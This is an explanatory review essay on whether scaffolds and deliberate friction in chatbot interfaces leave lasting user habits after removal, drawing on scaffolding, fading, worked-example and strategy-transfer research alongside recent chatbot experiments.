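# Do constraints in a chatbot's interface leave lasting habits once they are removed?

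## What a scaffold is, and what it would mean for one to fade cleanly

Some chatbot interfaces make people fill in a form, answer a question, wait, or confirm a choice before they get an answer. Designers add these constraints so that people will use the tool more carefully, and behavior often changes at once because the constraints leave people little choice. People's behavior after the constraints are removed is harder to predict.

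A student writing code for a robotics course is allowed to ask ChatGPT for help. Instead of an empty text box, the student sees three options: understanding something, implementing something, or debugging. Each option opens a short form, and the software combines the completed fields into a single prompt. After two lab sessions, the empty box replaces the form. The student may keep describing each problem the way the form required, or may paste in some code and type "fix this". In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. They found that students' prompts were better with the form, but the improvement did not last after it was removed.

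Education researchers have studied temporary help of this kind for fifty years. They call it a scaffold.

### Scaffolds and other supports

The term "scaffolding" comes from a 1976 article by the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, who watched a tutor help young children put together a wooden pyramid puzzle. The tutor handled the parts that were still too hard so that the child could concentrate on the rest. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, quotes their definition of scaffolding as help that lets a novice reach a goal "beyond his unassisted efforts". Pea stresses that the adult keeps checking what the child can do alone and adjusts the help to match. An onlooker would find it odd if a parent kept structuring an activity after the child had mastered it.

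Later reviewers tried to pin the idea down. Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2010), in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*, went through a decade of research and took three features as defining:

- Contingent support increases or decreases according to what the learner has just done.
- Fading is the gradual withdrawal of the support.
- Transfer of responsibility means that the learner takes over control of the task from the teacher.

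They found only a few studies of whether scaffolding works. Those few were encouraging, but measurement was the field's main problem.

The robotics form's support is not contingent, because every student gets the same fields however well they already prompt. It also does not fade, because it is removed all at once. It is doubtful that the form even meets the 1976 definition, since a graduate student can describe a bug in full sentences without help and may just not bother to. Researchers now use "scaffold" loosely, however. Herold and Seufert (2025), in *Who regulates?*, count prompts, hints and worked examples as scaffolds, whether or not they adapt to the learner. Many chatbot constraints are better described as friction, which is an effort, delay or extra step deliberately added to an interface to change what people do. An interface can be both a scaffold and a source of friction if the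 extra step also teaches something and the designer means to remove it.

Pea counts support as a scaffold only if it fades. He calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence," meaning that the ability belongs to the person and the tool together. He writes that support cannot fade in many activities that involve computers, because nobody could do them without the machine. By this definition, a chatbot constraint that its designer meant to be permanent has not failed as a scaffold if people stop behaving carefully once it is removed.

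Software that withdraws help often does so crudely. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace training service that limits what learners can request once they begin an independent attempt, without estimating whether they are ready. Its designers present this as a coarse withdrawal point and do not call it fading.

A scaffold fades cleanly, then, if the support goes and the person carries on, unprompted, with what the support had led them to do.

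### What can outlast a constraint

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) separates two kinds of benefit from a technology. Effects *with* it occur while a person is working with the machine. Effects *of* it, also called cognitive residue, are what the person keeps when working without the machine. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) illustrates the difference with a metronome. If a pianist plays more evenly while it ticks, that is an effect with the metronome. If the pianist later has a better sense of rhythm in general, that is an effect of it. For the robotics student, good prompts written through the form are an effect with the form, and good prompts typed into the empty box are an effect of it.

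Salomon and his co-authors argued that both effects depend on mindful engagement, so a student who fills each field with the least the software will accept should keep very little. Pea similarly worries that when educational software makes students choose from a menu of expert strategies, they may only imitate expert reasoning, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to count but was reacting to his owner's cues. He says it is an empirical question whether students still use the strategies without the menu.

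A person may keep three different things after a chatbot's scaffold is removed. The first is skill at the task, such as programming a robot. The second is a way of using the chatbot, such as stating a goal before asking for a draft. The third is an attitude to the chatbot, such as trust, liking, or a belief that careful prompting is worth the effort. These can change independently, so a student may learn to write excellent prompts without learning any robotics.

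*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI system. One group had panels for specifying goals and breaking the task into parts, but only during the first brief. On the second brief, without the panels, that group still wrote slightly better briefs than the other group. Their prompts also stated goals and steps more fully, scoring 14.43 against 11.07 out of 39. Yet after the first brief they had rated the AI as less helpful than the other group did, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers did not ask again after the second brief, so it is unknown whether the lower opinion also lasted.

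The better briefs are evidence of skill at writing *with* a chatbot, because everyone still had one. Other studies take away the chatbot itself and test what people can do alone. A good result on one kind of test does not guarantee a good result on the other.

### Three ways to constrain an exchange

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) collected 73 designs from 24 recent papers on interfaces that deliberately interrupt smooth use. The papers covered AI, social media and digital wellbeing. Most of the designs worked in one of three ways, and Chen and Gero built chatbot interfaces based on those three.

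| Mechanism | What it does | Example from Chen and Gero |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting a contribution | The user must supply information, reasoning or action that the chatbot would not normally need | The user drafts a tentative answer before the model replies |
| Restricting access | The interface delays, hides or sets conditions on an answer that would otherwise appear at once | The answer stays covered, and moving a slider reveals it for 15 seconds at a time |
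| Reshaping the answer | The interface changes the amount, form or role of what the model produces | The model replies only with questions |

The robotics form and the Microsoft panels both get the user to contribute. The categories overlap, because one of Chen and Gero's own interfaces requires a prompt of at least 20 words and also caps the reply at about half the prompt's length.

The mechanisms differ in what a user can carry over to another chatbot. A user who had to draft an answer first can keep doing so anywhere. When the interface covers the answer, the user would have to find a substitute for the cover, such as reading the answer once and then writing from memory. When the model replies only with questions, the careful behaviour is largely the model's, so the user would have to start asking those questions alone or tell the next chatbot to ask them.

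### The withdrawal experiment

The basic test needs two groups and at least two phases. Researchers randomly assign people to an interface with the constraint or one without it. Both groups do a task, and the researchers record the behaviour that the constraint is supposed to change. The researchers then remove the constraint, so that everyone has the same plain interface, and give everyone a new task. Ideally, they bring people back days or weeks later for another task, again with no constraint and no reminder of it.

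The untreated group is as necessary in the second phase as in the first because people improve with practice, tasks differ in difficulty, and tired participants type less. The treated group's results alone can't separate these factors from the effect of removing the constraint. The new task tests transfer, which is the use of something learned in one setting in a different one.

The delay distinguishes a lasting change from a fresh memory. Someone who has just spent half an hour stating goals in a panel may do it once more because the idea is still in mind. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. It takes repetition to form and must still occur later.

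Kewenig and colleagues used random assignment and included both phases, but participants worked on the second brief in the same session as the first. The researchers contacted them again after three days, and 159 replied. Of those who had used the panels, 54.4% could name the topic of the second brief, compared with 38.0% of the others. This was a fairly easy test of memory for the work, and it did not measure how anyone was prompting a chatbot three days later.

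### The retained share

One number can express the outcome of a withdrawal experiment. The retained share is the difference between treated and untreated people after removal, divided by the difference while the constraint was on:

retained share = (treated after − untreated after) ÷ (treated during − untreated during)

In an invented example, researchers count the prompts in which users say what they have already tried. While the form is in place, 70% of prompts in the treated group do this, compared with 40% in the untreated group, a gap of 30 points. After the form is removed, the figures are 52% and 43%, a gap of 9 points. The retained share is the second gap divided by the first, 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3. Most of the careful behaviour that remains in the treated group would have been there without the form, so the untreated group is needed for comparison. The treated group's fall from 70% to 52%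 would, on its own, suggest that about three quarters of the behaviour had survived. If a test two weeks later gives 46% and 43%, the retained share has dropped to 0.1.

In the Microsoft experiment, an AI judge scored the briefs on a four-point scale. The group with the panels had an advantage of 0.089 points on the first brief and 0.070 on the second, a retained share of 0.79. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, saw much larger advantages of 0.440 and 0.433, a retained share of 0.98. Neither share is precise. On the judge's scores, the 95% confidence interval for the change between the two briefs ran from a loss of 0.102 to a gain of 0.065, so the advantage could have nearly disappeared or grown by more than two thirds.

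Education researchers use a similar measure, the persistence rate, to study fadeout, which is the shrinking of an intervention's effect after the intervention ends, not the fading of a scaffold. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) connect fadeout with programmes as different as school curriculum reforms and the prevention of adolescent drug use. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, examined 87 randomized trials and found fadeout in most of them. The programmes' obvious features explained little of why some effects lasted better than others. *Timing Matters*, a review of reading research, cites a broad meta-analysis in which the persistence rate was 45% after six to twelve months and 18% after one to two years. Those programmes taught skills over a far longer time than any chatbot form has had, so a high retained share an hour after removal would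 be weak evidence of a lasting habit.

A withdrawal experiment can come out in four ways, shown here with invented gaps in percentage points.

| Outcome | Gap with the constraint on | Gap after removal | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 30 | 27 | 0.9 |
| Reversion | 30 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Fall below the untreated group | 30 | −6 | −0.2 |
| Effect only after removal | 1 | 12 | 12 (meaningless) |

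One study of high-school mathematics found both reversion and a fall below the untreated group. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had some students practise with plain GPT-4 and others with a version that had safeguards for learning. The plain version raised practice scores by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. The students then took an exam without any AI. Those who had used the plain version did 17% worse than students who had never had access. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, those who had used the guarded version did about as well as the untreated group, so they had lost their large advantage from practice.

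Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports a similar fall from randomized trials with 1,222 people, who did worse and gave up more readily once the AI was gone. In both studies the researchers took away the chatbot rather than a constraint, and the fall resulted from having had the help. Removing a constraint could in principle also cause a fall, for instance if people had relied on the form to plan for them, but these results do not show that it does.

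Intervention researchers use the term "sleeper effect" for an effect that appears only after the intervention is removed. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, a meta-analysis, found such effects in 3% of its comparisons between groups. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case with chatbots. Robotics students used one of two AI tutors for six weeks. One tutor replied with open-ended questions, and the other withheld help until the student had improved the prompt. In the last guided session, the two groups prompted in much the same way (p = 0.77). During a later project with an unconstrained chatbot, 13 of the 29 students who had used the questioning tutor mostly sought understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other (p = 0.017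 for the overall difference in prompting patterns). The study had no group without a tutor, so the difference could mean that the questioning helped or that the prompt correction did harm.

The retained share can't describe that result, because when the first gap is close to zero, dividing by it turns noise into a large number. A first gap of 1 point and a second gap of 12 give a share of 12. If a few participants had typed differently in the first phase, the first gap might have been −1 and the share −12, with exactly the same behaviour after removal. The share is usable only when the constraint clearly changed behaviour while it was on. Otherwise researchers have to report the two gaps separately, each with its margin of error.

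## How teachers and tutoring software withdraw support, and whether the schedule matters

The robotics students lost their form all at once, whether or not they were ready to work without it. Teachers and designers of tutoring software usually try to withdraw help in stages, so they need a rule for deciding when each stage should happen.

Under a fixed schedule, the designer sets the stages in advance, and every learner loses the same support at the same point. Under a performance rule, the learner loses support after succeeding and usually regains it after failing. Under learner's choice, learners can turn the support off with a button in the software.

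A fixed schedule requires no measurement, so even a printed worksheet can follow one. A schedule based on performance requires a reliable measure of success. Letting students choose when to drop support depends on them judging their own readiness, which they often do badly. Some press a tutoring program's hint button repeatedly until the answer appears. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI system's guardrails once they could. Still, Triana-Vera and López-Vargas (2025), in *Academic self-efficacy, online self-efficacy, and fixed and faded scaffolding*, concluded that scaffolding students fade themselves can raise their belief in their ability to learn, though that may not come with better work.

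### Blanking out one step at a time

The clearest case of fading comes from worked examples, which are problems printed with their solutions. Beginners learn well from them but eventually have to solve problems alone. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, tested a gradual transition with two ninth-grade classes in the lowest track of the German school system.

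The students calculated what it costs to run electrical devices. In one problem, a melting furnace runs day and night on 1,000 volts and 20 amperes, and electricity costs 0.22 marks per kilowatt-hour. The monthly bill takes three steps:

1. Power: 1,000 volts × 20 amperes = 20,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts.
2. Energy: 20 kilowatts × 720 hours in a 30-day month = 14,400 kilowatt-hours.
3. Cost: 14,400 × 0.22 = 3,168 marks.

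Each class worked through four problems of this kind. In the fading class, successive problems left more steps blank, working backwards from the last step. The comparison class alternated between complete worked examples and problems to solve in full, the usual method at the time.

| Problem | Steps the fading class had to supply | Steps the comparison class had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
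| 2 | Cost | Power, energy, cost |
| 3 | Energy, cost | None |
| 4 | Power, energy, cost | Power, energy, cost |

Every student had to supply six of the twelve steps, so the classes had the same amount of practice and differed only in where the blanks were. Both classes had scored about 24% on a pretest. Two days after the practice, they took a test with no worked steps. On new problems with the same structure, the fading class scored 79% and the comparison class 62%.

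The test also had two problems with a different structure. One gave the yearly cost of running a refrigerator and asked for its power, so students had to do the steps in reverse. The fading class scored 36% on these problems and the comparison class 21%, but with only 35 students that gap could easily be due to chance.

Because the teacher of both classes was one of the researchers and knew what they hoped to find, they ran a second experiment in a laboratory with 54 randomly assigned psychology students. This time the problems were about probability, and the researchers removed the first step of the solution first. Fading again helped on problems of the same structure. Students in the fading group also made fewer errors while practising, which accounted for their advantage. Students who go straight from reading a solution to producing a whole one make more mistakes, and these get in the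 way of learning.

Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, describe the same pattern across this research, in which fading reliably improves near transfer (to problems with the same structure) but not far transfer (to problems with a new structure). For a chatbot user, going from a debugging form to an empty box in the same course is fairly near transfer. Planning a holiday with a different chatbot is much farther, and research on worked examples gives little reason to expect a habit to carry over to it.

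Researchers haven't settled which step should be removed first. Atkinson and his colleagues found that learners take less time when the last step is removed first. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites later work by Moreno and colleagues in which novices learned most when the first step was removed first.

### Letting performance set the pace

A fixed sequence of blanks does not adjust for a student who is already lost. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared a fixed sequence with a rule based on student performance, using 65 high-school students learning to calculate the total resistance of a parallel circuit. Each problem again had three steps.

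On the fixed schedule, students saw two complete examples, then two problems with the last step left blank, two with the last two steps blank, and two with no worked steps. Under the performance rule, students saw one complete example and then a problem with the last step blank. A student who filled every blank correctly got one more blank in the next problem. After an error, the next problem showed the missed step and everything before it. For example, a student who had to supply steps two and three and got step two wrong would next see steps one and two worked out and supply only step three.

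Both groups practised on at most eight problems for up to 20 minutes, then solved six problems on paper without help. The performance group did better, both on problems like those they had practised and on problems with a new structure.

However, the performance rule also withdrew help faster. A student who made no errors would solve five whole problems, starting with the fourth, while the fixed schedule gave everyone only two. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from extra independent practice for able students rather than from matching help to need. A companion study, *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning*, varied only the pace. Slow withdrawal helped students who knew little beforehand, while the pace made no difference to those who knew a moderate amount. A slow schedule for everyone would therefore have served both groups without any matching.

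Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) made the same comparison in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, using a Cognitive Tutor, a program that coaches students through problems. Their performance rule removed worked steps based on how well each student understood the examples. In one laboratory experiment and one classroom experiment, they found evidence that students learned more with this rule than with fixed fading. In direct comparisons, then, the performance rule tends to work better, at least in subjects where software can mark each step right or wrong.

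### When the worksheet fades and the teacher does not

Written prompts are closer to a chatbot form than worked steps are, because they specify a kind of thinking but leave all of it to the student. In 2006, Katherine McNeill and three colleagues published a well-known test of fading such prompts. Seventh-graders in a chemistry unit learned to write scientific explanations, each with a claim, evidence, and reasoning that connected the two. Some students got detailed prompts for every investigation, while others got prompts that became less detailed as the unit went on. On a later test without prompts, the students whose prompts had faded gave better reasoning in their explanations, but only on some topics.

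Much like the robotics students in front of the empty box, the students with continuous prompts had full support until that test and none during it. McNeill's result is therefore the most direct evidence here that withdrawing support gradually can have a more lasting effect than removing it suddenly. However, the result took a whole teaching unit to achieve, and the advantage was patchy.

Martin, Tissenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Fading distributed scaffolds*, studied what a teacher adds while printed prompts fade. Two teachers taught the same ten-week physics unit, in which sixth-graders designed a roller coaster. The students recorded nine experiments in a journal whose prompts faded on a fixed schedule. They circled one of three hypotheses in the first three experiments, filled in a blank in the next three, and wrote the whole hypothesis themselves in the last three. The data tables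 went from partly completed to empty over the same period.

After each experiment, students explained whether the data supported their hypothesis, and the researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 3. With full prompts, the two teachers' students did not differ significantly. Both groups improved when the prompts first became sparser. With the fewest prompts, one teacher's 28 students fell back to their starting level, while the other's 44 students dropped well below theirs.

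Videos of class discussions suggested a reason. The first teacher kept checking what students understood and added help where they struggled, while the second more often told the whole class what to write. Neither teacher changed approach significantly as the journal's support faded, so the first teacher's students kept getting help when they struggled, and this partly sustained their work.

The cause remains uncertain because the study involved only two teachers and the experiments got harder as the prompts got thinner. Both groups improved by similar amounts on a final test of scientific practices, even though the quality of their journal explanations had diverged. Students whose work gets much worse as prompts fade therefore haven't necessarily learned less overall.

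Few chatbot users have anyone like the first teacher, so when a form disappears from an interface, usually nobody notices if a user's prompts get worse.

### Less feedback in practice

Designers can also fade support by giving it later or less often. LearnLab's *Fading* includes the timing of feedback among the things a tutor can fade, so a learner might get corrections immediately at first and after a delay later on.

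The main theory of why withdrawing support might help comes from research on physical skills. In experiments published in 1990, Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt had people practise a timed arm movement. Some received feedback on their errors after every attempt. Others received it after about half of their attempts, often at first and less often later. On a later test without feedback, the second group moved more accurately.

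The guidance hypothesis explains this result through two effects of feedback. Feedback steers a person towards the target, which improves performance while it continues, but it also saves the person from having to detect errors unaided. Someone who gets a correction after every attempt can come to rely on it, and has little else to guide them when it stops. Occasional attempts without feedback make people practise judging their own performance.

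If the hypothesis also holds for chatbots, the constraint that changes behaviour most while it is on may not be the one that leaves the strongest habits. When a form appears before every message, users don't have to remember the steps themselves. If it appeared in only half of the sessions, behaviour would look worse during the treatment, but users would have to recall the steps in the sessions without it. The analogy is loose, though, because feedback on an arm movement gives people information they can't easily get for themselves, whereas a form mostly asks for things the user already knows but hasn't bothered to type.

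### What the meta-analyses found

The experiments so far suggest that scaffolds should work better if they fade, and better still if they fade according to the student's performance. Brian Belland's research group tested both ideas by pooling studies of computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The group measured effects as g, the gap between the average scores of students with and without the scaffold, in standard deviations.

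Belland, Walker and colleagues' findings on whether the schedule matters changed as they added studies. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (2014) covered 35 studies with 97 outcomes. Scaffolds that changed with performance had larger effects than scaffolds that faded on a fixed schedule, and the average effect of fixed fading was not clearly above zero. The group's next paper, *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015), reported an average scaffolding effect of 0.53. Scaffolds that never faded had larger effects than those with fixed fading, and whether a scaffold faded explained 30% of the variation in results. The group hoped these findings would steer designers away from fixed fading.

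The full analysis reversed the ranking. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017) covers 144 experiments with 333 outcomes, and its average effect is 0.46. The group sorted the outcomes by the rule that each scaffold followed when it added or removed help:

| Rule for changing the support | Outcomes | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
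|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 13 | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Measured performance | 63 | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| Learner's choice | 41 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Support never changed | 216 | 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Fixed schedules moved from last to first in the ranking within three years, which shows how unreliable a ranking is when one category has only 13 outcomes.

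The table has too little data to show that fading is useless. Scaffolds that only faded, without ever adding help, contributed 12 of the 333 outcomes, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.87. That range is consistent with fading being slightly worse than constant support or nearly twice as good. Another 43 outcomes came from scaffolds that both added and removed help, so roughly one outcome in six involved any fading.

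The categories also differ in ways other than their rules. Many of the performance-based scaffolds were part of intelligent tutoring systems, where students could often ask for hints as well, so those studies mix a performance rule with learner's choice. Comparing studies of different software in different subjects gives weaker evidence than an experiment like Reisslein and colleagues', where the rule was the main thing that varied.

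The choice of test matters most when studying lasting habits. Many scaffolding studies never test learners without the support, and students who keep a scaffold have an obvious advantage on any test where they can still use it. The group sorted tests by whether they asked for concepts, principles or applications, which doesn't show whether students had help. It also pooled only cognitive outcomes, and a student who knows how to plan an experiment but no longer bothers once the prompts stop could do well on a test of those.

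Studies of worked examples usually end with problems that students must solve alone, and fading looks better in these studies. *Interest as Catalyzer* cites Crissman's meta-analysis of worked examples in secondary schools, which found that gradually removing solution steps was especially effective.

### A tutor that adds and withdraws help turn by turn

With language models, tutoring software can apply a performance rule during a conversation. In September 2026, Hou and colleagues reported a test of CoMeT, an AI programming tutor that changes its help according to what the learner has just done. The participants were 131 adults, nearly all under 27, who each wrote three short Python programs.

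Each task left a few decisions open, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a learner is stuck on one, or asks the tutor to write the code, the tutor first names the decision and points to where its answer can be found. If that doesn't help, the tutor asks again with a specific hint. Its third attempt works through a similar but smaller problem. After that, the tutor settles this one decision for the learner and moves on. As soon as the learner makes use of the help, the tutor returns to the lightest level. If r is the current level of help, the rule is:

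- r becomes 1 if the learner took up the last round of help.
- r becomes r + 1 if the tutor gave help and the learner did not take it up.
- r stays the same otherwise, for instance after a factual question that the tutor can simply answer.

Every participant also used two comparison tutors, one per task. One answered questions and wrote code on request. The other only asked questions, like the Socratic tutors in a later section. Both the question-only tutor and CoMeT relaxed their limits on help if a learner said they gave up or had been stuck for too long.

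The researchers counted a full answer as given up when the safety valve opened, which happened in 6.1% of CoMeT sessions and 16.0% of sessions with the question-only tutor. The tutor without restrictions produced a complete program in 59.5% of its sessions, but this figure measures a different event.

CoMeT also placed code or a plan in the learner's workspace more often than the other tutors did, in 48.1% of sessions compared with 23.7% for the unrestricted tutor and 9.2% for the question-only one. It gave this help in pieces, usually after asking about the decisions involved. Learners rated their effort higher than with the unrestricted tutor and were less frustrated than with the question-only tutor. These results all come from a single sitting with a tutor present. The study included no later test without one, so it is not known whether CoMeT's learners went on to make such decisions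 unprompted.

The study is more informative about how software can tell when to withdraw help. A human tutor can watch a child fit two blocks together, but a chatbot mostly has to rely on what the learner types, and people often ignore its questions. After the tutor's first attempt to help, only 37.0% of learners' next turns resolved the difficulty. The researchers examined 515 times when CoMeT reduced its help, and only 282 followed an answer to its question. In most of the other cases, the learner had pasted in a corrected plan or program without answering.

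They then checked how often the tutor later had to settle decisions that were still open when it withdrew help. It did so for 30.3% of these decisions when the learner had given a full explanation, and for 20.4% when the learner had only claimed to be fine. When the learner had written something substantial about a different decision, the figure was 65.0%, although that rests on only 20 decisions. Whether the message addressed the open decision was a better guide to the tutor's later involvement than the message's length or depth.

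CoMeT used length as a fallback when it had no other way to detect whether the learner had used the help. A chatbot form that switched off once users wrote long enough prompts would have the same flaw, because a user can write a long prompt without stating the goal.

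## Why people drop a strategy when nobody prompts it

People often stop using a method that has just worked for them, even when support is withdrawn at the right pace. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell showed this in 1967 with a memory game for first-graders. An adult pointed to several pictures, and after a short wait the child had to point to them in the same order. Children who whispered the pictures' names while they waited remembered more than those who stayed silent. The researchers then taught the silent children to whisper the names, and their recall rose to about the same level. When these children were allowed to choose whether to whisper, more than half stopped, and their recall dropped again.

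These children still knew how to repeat a few words to themselves, and doing so still helped, but nobody was telling them to do it anymore.

### Able to do it, but not doing it

Psychologists say a person has a production deficiency when they can use a strategy and benefit from it but do not use it unprompted. *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (Brown and DeLoache, 1977) contrasts this with a mediational deficiency, in which the person uses the strategy but does not benefit from it.

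When prompts get worse after a chatbot form is removed, users may never have learned to write a good prompt, or they may have a production deficiency, meaning they can write one but don't do so without being asked. If their prompts improve as soon as someone asks them to describe the problem as the form required, they had a production deficiency, and more lessons in prompting would do little for them. The robotics students probably had one, since they could presumably say what a program should do and what it did instead.

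People do not necessarily use the knowledge they have. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 79 college students used a chatbot while building a to-do list application. In 44% of the exchanges, students showed the heaviest form of reliance, asking for help without specifying what they needed and then using the reply as given. They relied on the chatbot in much the same way whether or not they had already mastered the material. Nobody withdrew any support in this study, so it is only a parallel to the memory game, but in both cases people's competence poorly predicted their behaviour.

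Production deficiency began as a theory about age. In 1966, Flavell and two colleagues reported that five-year-olds almost never named pictures to themselves while memorizing them, but ten-year-olds often did. In *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021) repeated the study in 17 laboratories. Older children again rehearsed more, but many five- and six-year-olds rehearsed at least sometimes. Production deficiency therefore seems to be less a stage people outgrow than a matter of how often they use what they know.

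Brown and DeLoache also criticized this research because the typical experiment recorded only whether children used one particular strategy, not what the other children did instead. Researchers who study chatbots can make the same mistake. A user who no longer states a goal in the first message may add it in the second, after seeing a draft, and a researcher who scores only first messages would conclude that the user had lost the habit.

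Longer training helps people keep a strategy, though mostly on the task where they learned it. Brown and Campione (1977), in *Memory Strategies in Learning*, describe slow-learning pupils who practised rehearsal over 12 days. The pupils saw four items, each from a different category, and had to recall the item from the category the researcher named. Six months later, eight of the ten pupils retested were still rehearsing. The researchers then gave them a slightly different task, in which items appeared in a row of windows and the pupils had to point to the window where a particular item had been. Rehearsal helps with both tasks, but on the new one the pupils showed no sign of it and did no better than untrained pupils.

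Kramer and Engle (1981), in *Teaching Awareness of Strategic Behavior in Combination with Strategy Training*, found the same split in 80 children with a mental age of about eight. Half learned to rehearse pictures in groups of four. On prompted lists of 20 pictures, these children recalled about 9.7 and the others about 8.3, a gap of 1.4. On unprompted lists, the gap averaged about 2.0 across tests that ran from the first day of training to about a week after it ended. The advantage was therefore larger without prompts, with a retained share of roughly 1.4 (2.0 divided by 1.4). Rehearsal training made no reliable difference to scores on two new memory tasks.

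A high retained share on the practised task can thus go with almost no transfer.

### Detecting, electing and connecting

In 2012, David Perkins and Gavriel Salomon proposed an explanation for such failures. They argued that to use something learned elsewhere, a person must notice an opportunity to use it, decide to act on that opportunity, and connect it to what they know. School exams make the first two steps easy to overlook, because students know from the question when to use what they learned, and the grade gives them a reason to do so.

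Suppose a university's chatbot displays the line "Open the source before you cite it" under every answer that contains a reference. A student uses the chatbot for a term and opens each source. The university then removes the line. Some weeks later, the student is writing an essay on school meals, and the chatbot supports a claim with an author, a journal and a year.

Detecting the occasion means noticing that this reference needs checking. An invented reference looks just like a real one, and nothing else in the answer gives it away. During the term, the student didn't have to notice this because the line was always there. Experiments by Perkins, Shari Tishman and colleagues suggest that this is often the weakest step. People who read stories about poor decisions seldom noticed the flaws in the reasoning, although many could repair a flaw once someone pointed it out.

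The student must then decide that checking is worth a few minutes. If the last ten references were sound, checking another looks like a waste of time, and ordinary users may have good reasons of their own not to check. People are also bad at judging how much a strategy helps them. Pressley, Borkowski and Schneider (1987), in *Cognitive Strategies*, cite experiments in which neither children nor adults could tell which strategies were working better while they were using them.

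Overconfidence also leads people to drop a strategy. Brown and Campione asked two groups of slow-learning children how many of ten pictures they would remember. Only 31% of the older group and 21% of the younger group came within two of their actual score, and most of the others expected to remember all ten. Children have no reason to rehearse if they expect to remember everything, just as a student has no reason to look up a false reference if they expect to recognize it.

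To connect, the student must know what checking this reference involves. Searching for the title will show that the article exists, but not that it supports the claim. A student who only glanced at titles during the term will know to do only that now.

Training can leave out part of a method in this way. In experiments that Brown and Campione describe, adolescents with intellectual disabilities had to remember where each of six items had appeared. They learned to rehearse the first three and only look at the last three, which raised their accuracy from 36% to 65%. They still often failed when searching their memory, because nobody had taught them to try the last three items first, before these faded. Once the researchers taught this too, accuracy rose above 80%.

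Small losses at each step multiply. In an invented example, the student notices half of the occasions to check a reference, decides to act on 60% of those, and then checks properly 80% of the time. The student therefore properly checks 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all references, or about one in four. With a reminder on every answer, the student notices every occasion, and the overall rate doubles to 0.48. It falls back to 0.24 when the reminder is removed, unless the student has meanwhile become better at noticing, more willing to act or more skilled. This calculation is simplified, since the steps can overlap or occur in a different order.

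Constraints differ in which steps they let people practise. In the example, a reminder lets the student practise deciding and checking, but not noticing. If the chatbot refused to continue until the student opened the source, the student would not practise deciding either.

### How far the new setting is from the old one

The student in the example was writing another essay with the same chatbot. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in 2002 that researchers had disagreed about transfer for a century partly because they had never agreed on what counts as a distant setting. They proposed six ways in which the context of a new task can differ from the context of the original one. For the habit of checking references, the differences might look like this:

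| Dimension | A near setting | A far setting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another essay on education | A question about a medicine |
| Physical context | The same library computer | A phone on a train |
| Time | Later the same day | A year later |
| Purpose | Another graded essay | A family decision |
| Social context | Working alone | Writing a document with colleagues |
| Modality | Typed answers with links | A voice assistant that reads answers aloud |

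A new setting can resemble the old one in one way and differ in another. In the Microsoft experiment, people wrote the second brief on a new topic, but for the same purpose and in the same session. The high retained share was measured under those conditions and does not predict what the same people would do on their phones a month later.

Barnett and Ceci also classified what the learner has to transfer, including how much the new task demands of memory. Some tests only require a person to carry out a procedure that the tester has named. Others require the person to remember several procedures, recognize which one fits and then carry it out. A user filling in a chatbot form only has to do the first, while a user facing an empty text box has to do the second. Removing the form therefore makes the task harder even if the user, the chatbot and the topic stay the same. This may be why the pupils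 who rehearsed consistently on one memory task did not rehearse on another.

### What remained when prompts for self-regulation stopped

Most chatbot constraints are meant to encourage self-regulation, which means planning, monitoring and correcting one's own work. Several experiments have tested whether people continue to self-regulate when the prompts stop.

In the largest study, Darvishi and colleagues (2024) followed 1,625 students in ten courses who reviewed each other's work. For four weeks, software flagged comments that were too vague or too much like the reviewer's earlier ones and suggested improvements. For the next four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. One kept the AI prompts, one lost them, one got a self-monitoring checklist instead, and one got both the prompts and the checklist. Discouragingly, students who lost the prompts wrote worse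 feedback than those who kept them. The checklist made up part of the difference, but adding it to the prompts didn't help further.

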